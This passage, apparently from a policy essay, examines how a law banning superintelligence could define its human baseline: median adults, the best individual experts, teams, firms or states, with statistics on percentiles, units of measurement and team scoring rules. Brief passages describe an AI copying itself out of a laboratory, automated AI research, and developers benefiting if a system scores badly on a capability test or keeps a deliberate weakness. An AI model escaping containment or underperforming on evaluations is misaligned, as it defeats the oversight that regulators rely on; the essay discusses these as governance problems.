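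Requiring all ten creates the opposite risk. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research and development without human input. It would need to reason and program well, but it might not need to keep a musical beat or draw circles with a mouse, which are both among the tests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the related criticism that human cognition is not really general and that the well-educated-adult standard is unnecessarily narrow.

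If the legal definition covers only machines that match ordinary people at every task, the argument that an ordinary-human baseline would apply before machines can automate AI research is weaker. A system could take over AI research and remain lawful because it was worse than ordinary people at an unrelated task, such as keeping a rhythm. A low baseline gives early warning only if the definition also covers machines that fail at a fair number of tasks.

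### AGI in American law

Section 1535 of the annual US defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, uses the term AGI several times but does not define it, so drafters cannot borrow a definition from it. The section creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts the committee among the act's most notable provisions on AI. The committee must develop policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

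AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section's definitions, which cover only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The first refers to the defence act for fiscal year 2019, whose definition covers, among other things, systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like" perception or cognition. That wording describes a kind of task but sets no level of performance. The omission does little harm because section 1535 tells officials to carry out a study and sets no prison penalty for approaching AGI. The committee can adopt a working definition and change it later.

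### The careful and competent driver

Road safety law offers a more useful precedent, because it already compares machines with a specified kind of human. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

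The government's consultation on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that this driver is better than average. The average includes people who drive drunk or distracted, and people who can drive well but don't always take care. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to beat overall. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

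Members of the public who discussed the phrase in government workshops often found it ambiguous, so the draft principles list behaviour that officials can test, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority more neatly defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition ties the phrase to real people whom a regulator could find and test.

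UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, goes further and models the human driver mathematically. Its general rule, in the copy on the legal research site Lexploria, requires a car to minimise risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. An annex provides two models of such a driver. Regulators can use either one to simulate a dangerous situation and judge whether a human could have prevented the crash.

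*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the simulated driver in the first model responds when another car cuts in. The driver starts to perceive the danger once the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and decelerates at up to 7.6 metres per second squared. The simulated driver in the second model anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, at up to 6 metres per second squared.

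Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because a near-crash is by definition one in which the driver avoided a collision, and the sample left out distracted drivers. Even so, the two models behaved quite differently from each other, though they are supposed to represent the same careful and competent person.

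A ban on superintelligence could copy the method. The statute would specify the human baseline, and a regulator would publish the tests and the scores to beat, so a developer would know the limit in advance. American law allows similar delegation even for crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court let Congress authorise the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the list of illegal substances.

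Describing good performance would be far harder for a ban on superintelligence than it is for self-driving cars. Driving is only one activity, yet two years after the Automated Vehicles Act passed, the British government was still consulting on how to describe good driving. A ban on superintelligence would need a similar description for negotiation, scientific research and every other activity on the regulator's list.

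Carmakers and AI companies would also have opposite incentives when testing their systems. A carmaker has to show that its vehicle is as good as the human before selling it, so it benefits from demonstrating what the vehicle can do. An AI company under the ban would have to show that its system was worse than the human, so it would benefit if the system did badly on the test. Caution favours a low human baseline for superintelligence, although it favours a demanding one for cars.

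### Would the ban cover AI already on sale?

By most definitions, a machine that matches ordinary people at most cognitive tasks is an AGI, not a superintelligence, so a superintelligence ban that used this baseline might cover products already on sale. That depends heavily on which tasks the regulator tests. In 2025 GPT-5 already got full marks in mathematics and writing when measured against a highly proficient adult, and it would have done at least as well against the median adult. If the regulator tested mainly written professional work, current systems would probably meet the definition. If the test gave as much weight to memory, vision and hearing as Hendrycks and colleagues do, GPT-5 would not have met the definition, and the regulator would need to test each new model.

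If the definition covered products on sale, prosecutors could charge companies whose software millions of people rely on, or leave the law unenforced. A judge might also apply the rule of lenity and read "human" as "the best humans", which would set the higher baseline that the legislature had declined to write. An explicit reference to the median adult would prevent that reading, but it would make prosecution or non-enforcement more likely.

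One reply is that banning AGI is the point. This position is coherent, and anyone who accepts the argument about automated AI research has a reason to hold it. But the law should then make that aim explicit, because people who signed a petition against machines that outperform all humans have not agreed to ban machines that equal the median adult. Renaming the offence "developing AGI" would not be enough, because *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition under which AGI performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, a higher standard than some definitions of superintelligence. The statute would have to state the baseline itself, whatever term it used for the machine.

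Another reply is to keep the low baseline and add conditions, as S. 2938 does with autonomy and self-modification. Autonomy is a sensible addition because it is separate from ability. Morris and colleagues grade the two separately, since people can use a very capable system only to answer questions or let it act on its own. Import AI noted that risks such as misalignment and concentration of power become serious at the highest level of autonomy in Morris and colleagues' scale.

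A model's autonomy and ability both depend partly on the software around it. Burnell and colleagues point out that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on its "harness", the tools and instructions that surround it. A company could sell a model without long-term memory or the software it needs to act alone, and let customers add both. The clause on easy modification in S. 2938 closes this loophole, but it also brings back into the definition many of the chatbots that the autonomy condition had excluded. How many depends on which modifications a court considers easy.

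A low baseline is much easier to defend when the definition includes other conditions. The comparison with ordinary people then only has to exclude narrow systems, such as chess programs and self-spreading computer viruses, while the other conditions identify the dangerous systems among the broad ones. The median adult is an adequate baseline for that purpose. But in the law described in Sanders and Casar's first summary, matching human performance across a broad range of tasks was sufficient by itself. For a law like that, the median adult is too low a baseline unless the legislature intends to ban AGI.

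## The best individual humans as the baseline

Most definitions of "superintelligence" require it to be better than the best people, so a ban that used the best individuals as its baseline would cover roughly what its title suggests. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines it as AI whose abilities "far exceed those of the best human brains in virtually all domains", much as Bostrom did in 1998. Matching the usual meaning has some legal value. If the baseline were low, a developer could cite *Bond*, the chemical weapons case, to argue that nobody would call its system superintelligent. That argument would be much harder to make about a system that outperformed every living expert.

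Usage varies, though. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. That is reasonable, since nobody is an expert in everything.

The best-human baseline also keeps expert-level tools lawful, so a program that reads scans as well as a good radiologist could stay on sale. This fits the campaign for a ban, because the Future of Life Institute introduces its Statement by distinguishing superintelligence from AI tools, which it says may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

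*AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, illustrates how much such a rule could permit. In its "Plan A", the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, the plan pauses development in the mid-2030s, once AI equals top human experts. That AI stays in use, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The figure is part of a scenario, not evidence, but it suggests that a best-human baseline could leave most of AI's economic effects, good and bad, outside the ban.

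Supporters can also argue that this baseline marks the point at which no individual can check the system's work, since anyone who is still better than the system at a task can look for its mistakes. This argument is weakened by the fact that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. *From AGI to ASI* mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step of a proof. In other fields, checking breaks down well before a system surpasses the best human. If a hospital's diagnostic system outperforms all its own doctors, a better doctor on another continent is little help in checking it.

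### Three versions of "the best human"

The phrase could refer to the best all-rounder, to the best person at each task, or to a high percentile of professionals.

A machine could beat the best all-rounder at every cognitive task and still lose to a specialist at each one. In the decathlon, for example, Kevin Mayer set the world record in 2018 while running the 100 metres in 10.55 seconds, almost a second slower than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Chalmers' "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, uses the best all-rounder as its baseline. This baseline is a poor choice for a statute because identifying the best all-rounder requires deciding how much each task counts. The decathlon has a points table for this, but there is no accepted way to weigh composing a symphony against auditing a bank.

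Taking the best person at each task as the baseline produces a composite that no single human matches. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes this level as the intelligence that "large collections of top human experts would have if combined", and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond it. It illustrates the composite as the ten most competent people the reader knows of, combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never tires.

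The word "combined" could mislead a drafter into thinking that the experts work together. The composite baseline uses the best chemist for a chemistry task and the best lawyer for a legal task, each working alone. If the two worked together on a patent case, they would be a team, which is a higher baseline.

A high percentile is the easiest version of this baseline to measure. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The institute calls this AGI, so anyone who used this test in a ban would need to explain why it should define superintelligence. "Levels of AGI" also includes a higher threshold, the 99th percentile.

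### How far ahead are the best people?

Simple statistics show how different these versions can be. Suppose a skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most people near the median and fewer further out. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. One can estimate the best score in a group by finding the score that only one person in a group of that size would be expected to exceed.

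| Position | Share of people above it | Standard deviations above the median |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 | 1.28 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 | 2.33 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 |
| Best of a million | 1 in a million | 4.8 |
| Best of eight billion | 1 in eight billion | 6.3 |

Measured in standard deviations, the 99th percentile is closer to the median (2.33 away) than to the best person in the world (about 4 away). A legislature that replaced "the best human" with "the 99th percentile" would therefore lower the baseline more than it would by then moving from the 99th percentile to the median.

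The size of the group also matters, and the world's eight billion people include babies and everyone else who has never tried the task. If only 10,000 people practise a skill, the best of them is about 3.7 standard deviations above the median practitioner.

A regulator can't test eight billion people, and a small sample gives little information about the very top scores. Suppose it tests 1,000 people at random. In nine samples out of ten, the sample's median would be within about 0.07 standard deviations of the true median, and its 99th percentile within about 0.2 of the true 99th percentile. The top score would vary much more, between about 2.75 and 3.9 standard deviations above the median. Even 3.9 is far below the 6.3 expected for the best of eight billion people, so the regulator would have to guess the shape of the curve beyond its data.

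That guess could easily be wrong. If one person in 10,000 had rare training that put them far ahead of everyone else, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all such people about 90% of the time. The scores would look like an ordinary bell curve, and the regulator would have no reason to suspect that the best people were much better than the curve predicted.

Skills need not follow a bell curve, which tends to appear when many small, independent influences add up. If the influences multiply, as when a good memory makes every hour of practice more useful, the best people are much further ahead of everyone else. For example, if each standard deviation multiplied a person's output by 1.5, someone at the 99th percentile would produce 2.6 times as much as the median person, and the best of eight billion would produce 13 times as much. Other skills have a hard limit. A careful child can play noughts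 and crosses as well as anyone in the world. IQ scores do follow a bell curve, but largely because psychologists scale them that way. The figure of 6.3 standard deviations therefore illustrates the problem but should not go into a statute.

### The AI Futures Project's margin

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, distinguishes matching the best humans from greatly exceeding them. A "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the leading human experts at almost every cognitive task. For superintelligence, the gap between the AI and the best humans must also be "2x greater" than the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The forecast's formula for a similar milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, makes clear that "2x greater" means twice as great, not three times.

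The forecast illustrates both definitions with a scenario in which the AI arrives in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and a superintelligence could outperform the best human at those jobs by the required margin.

The "median professional" in this definition is the hypothetical median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job. Real professions differ in how selective they are. The median concert violinist is already close to the best, so a small improvement on the best violinist would count as superintelligent, while a less selective profession would require a much larger improvement. Imagining the same trainees for every job removes this difference.

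In its forecast, the AI Futures Project measures the gaps in standard deviations. An AI that outperforms everyone on Earth has no useful percentile in the real population, so the project imagines drawing unlimited people from parallel Earths, asks what share of them the AI would outperform, and converts that share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The earlier *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measured the gap between AI researchers in doublings of skill.

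The unit the law uses to measure the gap can greatly change the threshold for superintelligence. Suppose the median trained professional finds 10 security flaws a month and the best finds 40, and that 3.5 million people have the training, so the best is about 5 standard deviations above the median. An AI that finds 40 a month matches the best human, but the number it must find to be superintelligent at this task depends on the unit.

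| Unit of measurement | Gap from median to best | Flaws a superintelligence must find |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 30 flaws | 40 + 60 = 100 |
| Doublings | 2 doublings | 40 doubled 4 times = 640 |
| Standard deviations, if flaws found follow a bell curve | 5 deviations of 6 flaws each | 10 + (15 × 6) = 100 |
| Standard deviations, if the logarithm of flaws found follows a bell curve | 5 deviations, each multiplying the number by 1.32 | 10 multiplied by 1.32 fifteen times = 640 |

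A machine that found 300 flaws a month would be lawful or unlawful depending on the unit of measurement. Using standard deviations wouldn't solve this, because the answer would then depend on the shape of the distribution. A regulator couldn't check that shape by testing people, since fewer than one person in 10⁵⁰ would be 15 standard deviations above the median.

Even a gap measured in doublings needs careful wording. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the AI as "2 doublings more" above the top researcher than the top researcher is above the median. They also describe the AI's lead over the top researcher as twice the top researcher's lead over the median. If the best person is two doublings above the median, as in this example, both descriptions put the AI four doublings above the best person. If the best person found 80 flaws, three doublings above the median, the first description would require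 five doublings and the second six.

A margin would also delay the ban, possibly at the worst time. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes *AI 2040* as expecting only two months between TED-AI and superintelligence in its default trajectory. The AI Futures Project's forecast is much less certain, with simulated progress after AI research is automated ranging from superintelligence within months to a fizzle. But if two months is even roughly right, a regulator that found a machine had matched the best humans would have less time to act than most courts take to hold a trial. Plan A avoids this delay by pausing at TED-AI, when AI matches the best humans, instead of allowing a margin.

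Even without the margin, a best-human baseline leaves a gap in protection. In the forecast, AI can fully automate AI research before it matches top experts at virtually everything else. A ban with this baseline could therefore fail to cover AI that had taken over the work of designing better AI, which is what supporters of an ordinary-human baseline fear. Plan A needs separate rules for this, including a ban on runaway intelligence explosions and full transparency about AI research. A statute with a best-human baseline would probably need similar rules.

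### Finding the champions

Few tasks have a recognised champion. Chess players have ratings, but nobody keeps a world ranking of negotiators or hospital managers. Even a champion may not be the best at the task. Magnus Carlsen gave up his world chess title in 2023 because he did not want to play another title match, though he was still the top-rated player. A regulator that tested only his successor would have set the baseline too low.

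The best people are busy, and some would not want to lose to a machine in public. If they decline to be tested, the highest recorded human score is lower than it would have been, and the machine seems to surpass the best humans before it has. In a criminal trial, the developer could argue that an absent expert would have beaten the machine. The prosecution would have to rule that out beyond reasonable doubt without the expert's score.

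Experts who do agree to take part may have a stake in the result. Many of the best AI researchers work for the companies that the law would regulate, and a high human score would help keep their employer's system lawful. An expert who wanted the ban to apply could deliberately do badly. Paying for high scores would make that less likely. Where records such as competition results exist, a regulator could use those instead, but the conditions seldom match those of the machine's test.

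### Ties and the last human win

If the best human and a machine both score 100 out of 100 on a test, a law that covers machines that "exceed" the best human does not apply, however much better the machine might be on harder questions. The law would apply if it covered machines that "match" the best human, even if the test was so easy that thousands of people would have got full marks. The obvious remedy is a harder test, but it would need questions that the best human can't answer and some way to mark the answers.

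On some tasks, examiners can assess answers that surpass their own, because a solution is much easier to check than to find. A regulator can time a computer program without knowing how to make it faster, and can score a chess machine by its results against other machines. Advice on a divorce or a foreign policy crisis is harder to judge, because examiners may not recognise an answer better than their own.

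Speed could also break ties, if the law counts it. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland required a "superhuman AI researcher" to work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher and to run as 30 times as many copies. The later *AI Futures Model* dropped both conditions and required only that the AI match the productivity of the best researchers. A ban would also have to specify whether speed counts, because that determines whether a machine that does equally good work as the best lawyer, but finishes a month's work in an hour, has tied with her or easily beaten her.

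The introduction to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". If a statute used those words, a developer could argue that its AI fell outside the definition by finding one cognitive task at which somebody still beat it. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that AI abilities will be jagged, well above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so such a task might exist for years. A developer could also leave one weakness in place on purpose.

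If a definition requires a machine to beat the best human at every task, a machine could fall short by chance alone. A machine with a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 100 independent tasks has only a 37% chance of winning all 100. Most definitions therefore allow exceptions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the phrase "nearly all". A number, such as 90 tasks out of 100, would be clearer. The drafter should still decide which tasks can be exceptions, because a machine may be safer if it can't write working software, but not if it merely loses at crosswords.

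### Panels and percentiles instead of champions

A statute could avoid the search for the best person in the world by using the highest scorer on a panel that the regulator recruits under published rules. Whether a system counts as superintelligent would then not depend on people outside the panel. But the recruitment rules would largely determine the baseline. The best of 100 randomly chosen practitioners would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the median practitioner, while the best of a panel of prizewinners could score far higher.

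*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula for such comparisons. To reach the paper's superintelligence level, an AI must outperform vetted groups of experts in every family of tasks tested, among other requirements. Within each family, the formula divides the AI's average lead by the standard error, which measures how much that average might vary by chance. The AI passes if the result reaches a set number, such as 2. Suppose it leads by an average of 4 points on 25 tasks, and the leads have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10 divided by the square root of 25, or 2. Dividing 4 by 2 gives 2, so the AI just passes.

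The formula can show that a lead is real, but not that it is large. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.2, and an average lead of 0.4 points is enough to pass. A drafter who turned the Future of Life Institute's "significantly outperform" into a statistical test would remove the large margin that most readers would expect from those words. The scale also allows the best existing software to be used as the baseline instead of the experts, which a ban with a human baseline would have to exclude.

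A high percentile is easier to estimate than a panel's top score, and one person's refusal to take part hardly affects it. But many people may still be better than a machine that reaches it. Among a million practitioners, 10,000 are above the 99th percentile, so some people can still check the work of a machine at that level.

A legislature could presume that a machine above the 99th percentile of human performance is better than the best human, and let the developer rebut the presumption by producing a person who beats it. The developer, which has the money and the motive, would then have to find and pay that person. This would suit licensing and shutdown orders. Criminal cases are harder, because American prosecutors must prove every element of an offence. But in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove a defence of extreme emotional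 disturbance, since the prosecution still had to prove the crime itself. Congress could similarly make it an offence to build a machine above the 99th percentile, and allow a defence if the developer proves that a named human still does better.

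## Expert teams, firms and states as the baseline

A machine could beat the best individual at every task and still lose to a team of such people working together. A group baseline therefore compares the machine with an organisation, such as an expert team, a company or a state.

One argument for a group baseline is that organisations do most of the hardest intellectual work. Nobody designs an airliner, tests a new drug or trains a leading AI model alone. If a law compares a machine with one aircraft engineer, a better result from the machine proves little, because the engineer couldn't design an airliner alone.

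Containing a dangerous AI would also fall to organisations. A system that tried to copy itself out of a laboratory would face the developer's security team, then the companies whose computers it used, and eventually the police and intelligence agencies. A police force can catch a criminal who is cleverer than any of its detectives because it has more people, better records and more time. For the same reasons, institutions might be able to stop an AI that was only cleverer than any individual. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* similarly suggests that an AI would probably have to reach the level of a large scientific institute before it could improve itself. If this is right, a ban that starts at the level of the best individual would prohibit machines that people could still control.

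### Speed, numbers and quality

Organisations outperform individuals mainly because they have more people, and a machine could make up for that in several ways. One of the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer at 10,000 times normal speed and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

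A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom suggests a gap in intelligence at least as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Such a system could solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve together.

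A group baseline detects the first two forms well. Suppose a machine is no cleverer than a competent engineer but works 10,000 times as fast. A test that marks only the quality of its answers would rate it as a competent engineer, while a comparison with an engineering firm would show that it can do the whole firm's work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, argues that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, because it doesn't have to divide the task or spend time communicating. The guide notes a possible exception because a group's members bring different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could also try different approaches in turn.

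Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A ban on only one form would therefore leave two other routes to that form.

### Definitions that refer to organisations

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says it is conceivable that within ten years AI systems will be more skilled than experts in most fields and match the "productive activity" of one of the biggest companies of 2023. This forecast combines an individual baseline for skill with a corporate baseline for output, and a drafter could easily turn it into a formal definition.

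The corporate part would need more detail. In 2023 Walmart was the largest company by revenue, with about 2.1 million employees, while Apple was the largest by market value, with about 160,000. "Productive activity" could mean sales, profit or hours of work, and much of Walmart's work is moving and selling goods, which is hardly a cognitive task. The requirement of expert skill matters because a system could otherwise match a corporation's output by answering billions of simple questions.

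In the Huge Conversations interview *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it could do better AI research than "the whole OpenAI research team" and run OpenAI better than he could. Only the research test uses a group baseline, since the management test compares the system with Altman alone. He also mentioned a system better than "other people at their jobs", which is closer to the best-human baseline.

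Altman's research test is close to what Good's intelligence explosion requires, since a machine that outperforms a leading laboratory can presumably design its own successor. But it is a poor test for a statute because the regulated company would control its own baseline. OpenAI could raise its threshold by hiring 500 more researchers, and a weaker laboratory could break the law with a machine that would still be legal at OpenAI.

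Altman also said the test is met when the best use of the company's computing power is to let the AI decide which experiments to run. This criterion might be useful to a regulator, who could check company records to see who chooses the experiments instead of staging a contest. A company could evade the check by having a manager approve whatever the AI proposed, but a high approval rate would be evidence that the AI was choosing.

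Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, coined the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was describing "powerful AI", not superintelligence, and said this AI might consist of several interacting models. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. According to passages quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, the developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or collaborating as people do.

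Amodei's definition compares the AI's intelligence with that of one Nobel Prize winner, although his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" suggests that the baseline is a country. The speed and the number of copies describe what the developer could do with the AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei compares such AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Only about a thousand people have ever won one, so nobody could assemble such a country for a test. A statute based on his definition would have to require testing one copy against individual experts and regulate the number of copies separately.

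### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If superintelligence only requires surpassing every individual human, large companies arguably achieved it long ago. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* adds that organisations have preferences, as economists routinely assume, and considerable power to achieve them. It counts an organisation's information technology as part of it.

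AI Impacts lists several reasons why groups outperform individuals. A large accounting firm can complete more audits than one accountant, and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any one doctor. Group members also teach each other and catch each other's mistakes. In experiments by Shaw (1932), as AI Impacts summarises them, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

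Larger groups don't always do better. Taylor and Faust (1952), also in AI Impacts' survey, found that groups outperformed individuals at games like twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments are generally weak evidence about corporations because the groups were small and the tasks short. Many also compared groups with typical individuals, so they don't show that a group outperforms its best member.

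Some tasks probably can't be done just by adding people. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed. It also points out that no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. Adding people lets a firm do more tasks at once, but it does not make anyone think faster, and a firm can use a brilliant idea only if one of its members has it and the others recognise its value.

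Communication causes further losses. *The UFAI among us* describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy and bad at passing it up, so a junior employee's discovery may never reach the people who could use it. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can respond as quickly as any other person, but the company's collective intelligence contributes only through procedures that managers worked out in advance, perhaps over months. Another commenter on AI Impacts' page notes that a company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years.

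*Intelligence explosion in organizations* reports a different objection from Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, who thought that organisations were less versatile than people. Bostrom gave a similar reason in 1998 for excluding companies from his definition of superintelligence, but he allowed a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers". A thousand cooperating AI systems could therefore count as one superintelligence under a definition that excludes a company of a thousand employees. This difference is defensible if the AI systems exchange information fast enough to act as one mind, but a statute would have to specify how fast that is.

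Both sides of the dispute seem right about different tasks. Companies are far better than any individual at work that people can divide and check in parts, such as designing an aircraft, but little better than their best member at work that depends on one insight. Whether a drafter calls companies superintelligent doesn't affect the ban, as long as the offence covers only AI. The mix of tasks in the regulator's test does affect it, because replacing the best individual with a firm raises the baseline enormously for divisible tasks and hardly at all for the rest.

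### How to score a team

A team's score depends on the scoring rule as well as its members. Suppose a regulator gives five experts a set of hard problems and, working alone, they solve 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of them. Suppose also that each expert's success on a problem is statistically independent of the others'.

| Scoring rule | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Average member | 40% |
| Best member, chosen in advance | 60% |
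| Any member succeeds | 93% |
| Joint answer by vote, with three correct votes needed | 31% |
| Joint answer after discussion, if the team accepts a member's correct solution three times in four | 70% |

Multiplying the five experts' chances of failure (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) gives about 0.07, so at least one expert succeeds on about 93% of problems. If the team accepts the correct solution in three-quarters of those cases, it scores about 70%.

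A machine that solves 65% of the problems beats the average member, the best member and the voting team. It loses to the team that discusses its answers, and it loses by a wide margin if the team gets credit for every problem that any member solves. The same machine can therefore meet or fail the legal definition against the same five people, depending on how they work together and how they are scored. The scoring rule made a similar difference when Epoch AI, a research institute, compared AI with teams of mathematicians on its FrontierMath problems.

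The voting team does worse than its average member because at least three experts must be right on the same problem, and the three weakest are often wrong. A team that knew its strongest member would do better to follow that person every time. Voting works better when each member is right more often than not, or when wrong answers are scattered enough that two votes win.

Counting any member's success tends to overstate what a team can do, because the team gets credit for a correct answer even if the other four members would have rejected it. The rule is a version of the best-human baseline and involves no teamwork. The 93% also depends on the experts failing on different problems. If the four weaker experts solved only problems that the strongest also solved, the score would fall to 60%. Experts who trained at the same universities may well fail on the same problems.

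A team's joint answer is the best measure of an organisation, but a regulator can't calculate it from individual scores. A team can talk itself out of a correct answer, or combine partial ideas to solve a problem that no member could solve alone. The regulator therefore has to let the team work together and mark its joint answer.

The baseline also depends on who is on the team. According to AI Impacts, Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that a group's performance across tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups with a history of working together detected deception better than newly formed ones. A panel of distinguished experts who have never worked together might therefore set a lower baseline than an ordinary team that has worked together for years, so a regulator would do better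 to hire existing teams.

### AlphaGo against five professionals

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played one game against this kind of team in May 2017, at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. The team had five leading Chinese professionals: Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang. They consulted one another and played as a single side, so the match used the joint-answer rule. They resigned after 254 moves. In the same week, AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

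AlphaGo therefore surpassed both the best individual and an expert team, so the choice between those baselines would have made no difference. One would expect this in Go because a side chooses one move at a time, so five players can check each other's calculations but can't each do a fifth of the work. Chess is similar. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet.

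The match doesn't show whether the team was stronger than its members, or by how much. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so a narrow win could be a very safe one. Ke Jie's half-point loss in his first game therefore doesn't show that he played better than the team, which resigned. One game is also too few to measure a team's strength. A contest to design a computer chip or investigate a fraud would be more informative about a group baseline, because the experts could divide the work.

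### Which organisation, and how would it take the test?

"A firm" is a much vaguer baseline than "an expert", because firms differ far more in size than people do in ability. *What is the relevance of profit per employee* acknowledges that many corporations fail and treats only the largest and most successful as candidates for superintelligence. A statute that named a typical firm would set a far lower bar, since most firms have only a few employees.

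An organisation's size does not reliably indicate its ability. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, as the number of scientists grew. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The estimate also depends on which advances historians choose to list. But if even part of the decline comes from the difficulty of organising more people, a firm with ten times the staff may be only slightly better at research.

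A regulator can avoid most of this by specifying the team, for example eight specialists with five years' experience, a month for each task and a budget of $1 million. Eight people are few enough to hire, and patent law offers some support for a baseline with several members, since its hypothetical skilled person is sometimes a team.

Large firms can't be hired in the same way, and their most impressive work takes too long for a test. Boeing launched its 787 airliner in 2004 and delivered the first one in 2011. A regulator could instead compare the machine's work with the records of a finished project, but the machine may have learned the solution from its training data. The regulator could avoid that problem by asking for a new design, but would then have no human result to compare it with.

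States are even harder to use as a baseline, because no government can stage a real attempt to overthrow itself. A regulator would have to rely on simulations, and the people who run a simulation can greatly influence its result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise, a force led by the retired general Paul Van Riper sank 16 US warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and continued under tighter rules. A prosecutor would have trouble using such an exercise to prove what a machine could do to a state.

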